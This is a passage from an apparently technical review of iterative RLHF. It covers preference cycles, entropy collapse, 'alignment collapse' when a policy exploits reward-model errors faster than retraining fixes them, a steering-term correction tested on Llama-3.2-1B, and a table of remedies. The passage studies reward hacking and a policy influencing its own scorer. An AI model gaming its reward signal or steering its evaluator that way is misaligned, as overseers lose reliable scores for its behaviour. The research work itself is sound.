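| 6 | 33 / 34 / 34 | 63 / 14 / 23 |

With strong updates, the policy first favours valve, which makes washers the best reply. Once washers is common, sponge does well against it, and then valve does well against sponge. Each update improves on the previous policy, but after six rounds the policy is almost back where it began. Someone who tested each version only against its predecessor could mistake this for steady progress.

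Refreshing the reference can be enough to destabilise the loop. In the original tap cycle, where each answer wins two times in three, on-policy training at $\beta = 0.1$ is just stable around the balance with a fixed reference and unstable at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 1$ the balance is unstable for every update strength. DPO is more sensitive than IPO. In the 80% cycle with $\alpha = 0.5$, its balance becomes unstable at $\eta\lambda = 1.25$ instead of 5. (The equilibrium methods for cyclic preferences avoid this problem by controlling the size of each step.)

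### Sampling and collapse

When preferences do follow a ranking, the same rule can cause entropy collapse. At $\alpha = 1$, the top answer's advantage accumulates until the policy always gives that answer. This result assumes a *strongly transitive* ranking, in which an answer beats those ranked far below it at least as often as it beats those ranked just below it. The Bradley-Terry model always has this property.

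At lower values of $\alpha$, the top answer can still come close to 100% if the updates are strong enough. Chen and colleagues argue that a more varied reference can't fundamentally prevent this, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. Their argument holds for a full reset. With a partial refresh, the final policy still depends on the original reference, but the win rates affect it $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as strongly as they would with a fixed reference.

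The choice of which answers to compare also affects the result, even within a single round:

- **No fixed sampling rule is always safe.** For any fixed distribution of candidates, there are preferences for which IPO fails to give the majority winner the highest probability. If a majority winner exists, some distribution will put it first, typically by sampling better answers more often.
- **Sampling can change the order.** For some rankings that aren't strongly transitive, different candidate distributions can move the best answer to any position except last.
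- **Sampling good answers more often can widen their lead.** With strongly transitive preferences, the order stays the same. But if a few good answers compete among many poor ones, drawing more candidates from the top increases the gaps between the good answers.

On-policy training makes the last effect repeat itself, because a policy that favours the best answer also samples it more often.

To test their predictions, Chen and colleagues used ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, which scores each response on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. From the resulting preference matrices, they kept the 4,924 that were strongly transitive and the 118 that had cycles. They then applied the update rule to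 each of these matrices for 3,000 rounds.

Higher values of $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ made the cyclic cases oscillate more and drove the entropy of the transitive ones towards zero. The same patterns appeared in example matrices even when the researchers estimated each win probability from only five simulated votes.

These experiments did not train a language model. The cycles also came from switching attributes at random between pairs, so they don't show that people's preferences are cyclic. Even with that procedure, only 1.6% of prompts produced a matrix that the researchers classed as cyclic. Collapse onto one answer is therefore probably a more common danger than oscillation.

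### How a policy shifts its own scorer

Policy training normally treats the reward model as fixed. In a loop, however, the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy also changes future scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out the effect that ordinary training leaves out. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's weights after retraining on the policy's answers. If $J$ is the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, its full gradient is

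$$\nabla_\theta J \;+\; \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the *steering term*, measures how a change in the policy alters the retrained reward model and therefore the scores that the policy will receive. Including it is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

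Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's weights change if answer $y$ counts slightly more in its training, and $g$ is the direction of change in those weights that raises the policy's average score fastest. If the reward model overrates a strange answer, a judge's verdict will usually lower that answer's score. The steering term accounts for this drop in advance, which makes the answer less attractive.

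Without this term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits an error in the reward model, and by the time retraining corrects it, the policy has moved on to answers that the reward model hasn't yet been trained on. They also describe cases where retraining reinforces the error.

The exact term is too expensive to calculate for a large network because it requires inverting a huge matrix. The researchers simplify it by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score:

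$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the true quality. Suppose the strange answer scores 3 and has a true quality of 0, while the valve answer scores 1 and deserves it. If the squared gradient is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.8, the strange answer falls to 0.6 and the valve answer stays at 1.

The simplification may also make the method safer. The full steering term rewards any answer that would make the retrained scorer give the policy higher scores, even if those scores are mistaken. The simplified term raises underrated answers and lowers overrated ones.

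Since nobody knows $U$ during normal training, a second version estimates the error from how much the answer's score changed at the reward model's last update. If the score fell, it was probably too high. For comparisons, both versions use the error in the predicted win probability instead of the error in a single score.

### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy generated eight answers of up to 32 tokens, and the software selected one for the policy to imitate. Ordinary training picked the answer with the highest reward-model score, while the new methods added their correction to the scores before picking. A frozen copy of the original model rated the answers by the probability it assigned to their tokens.

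Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge's verdicts, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Correction from score changes, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
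| Correction using verdicts, against correction from score changes | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

The 63% result depends on information a developer wouldn't normally have. That version consulted the judge about all eight candidates before choosing one, while ordinary training used the judge only to label the chosen answer. Someone with that many verdicts could simply pick the judge's favourite, which would be a fairer baseline.

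The 55% result is more relevant to practice, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Its p-value of 0.029 accounts only for variation between questions, and the experiment used one training seed, so a second run might give a different result. The estimated errors had the right sign about 93% of the time, which suggests that the method measured what it was meant to. Neither version noticeably changed accuracy on general knowledge tests.

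The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point. This assumption was false at all 81 points the researchers checked in a small simulation, but the simplified correction still had nearly the same direction as the exact one.

### When retraining helps

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining reduces overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can feed a harmful cycle. Further tests by Gauthier and colleagues largely reconcile the two papers. Their small simulation used a reward model with two layers of 32 units and a memory of only the last 50 answers. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past answer let ordinary training approach the best possible result, but increasing the memory from one answer to 500 didn't reliably help.

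A small reward model trained only on recent comparisons may correct one error by creating another. Wolf and colleagues' best version pooled all the comparisons, trained a new reward model on them and restarted the policy. Their language-model test also ran for four rounds instead of 500, so it can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

Retraining also needs information that the reward model doesn't already have. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports only a limited gain from retraining a reward model's last layer on labels made from its own scores. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) combined first-round comparisons with new pairs comparing the updated policy's answers with the previous policy's. The policy did better when the reward model was trained on this mixture than on either source alone.

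| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | Too little data, and forgotten corrections | Wolf and colleagues' simulation, with supporting results from Gauthier and colleagues and from Meta | Reward-model training takes longer each round |
| Restart the policy | Damage carried over from earlier rounds | Wolf and colleagues' simulation | Each round repeats earlier training |
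| Use a larger reward model | Errors that a small scorer can't correct | Both groups' simulations | Every score takes more computation |
| Keep the reference fixed, or refresh it slowly | Collapse and oscillation | Chen and colleagues' proofs and calculations | The policy can't move as far |
| Mix in answers from a fixed source | Oscillation | Chen and colleagues' proofs | Fewer comparisons concern the policy's current answers |
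| Add the steering correction | Repeated exploitation of the scorer | One small language-model experiment | The practical version gained little |

Pooling is the easiest choice to defend because it needs no new labels and both simulations and production use support it. If a restart is too expensive, a developer can save a version of the model from each round and return to an earlier one when human judgments and reward-model scores diverge. Anthropic's practice of showing crowdworkers several versions at once can also keep the comparisons varied.

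Some remedies conflict. When a developer pools the comparisons from four equal batches, only a quarter of them concern the latest policy's answers, and Meta's reward models performed close to chance on live chats they hadn't trained on. The developer therefore still needs to test the reward model separately on the newest answers, since good accuracy on the whole collection can hide poor accuracy on the part that the next update will use.
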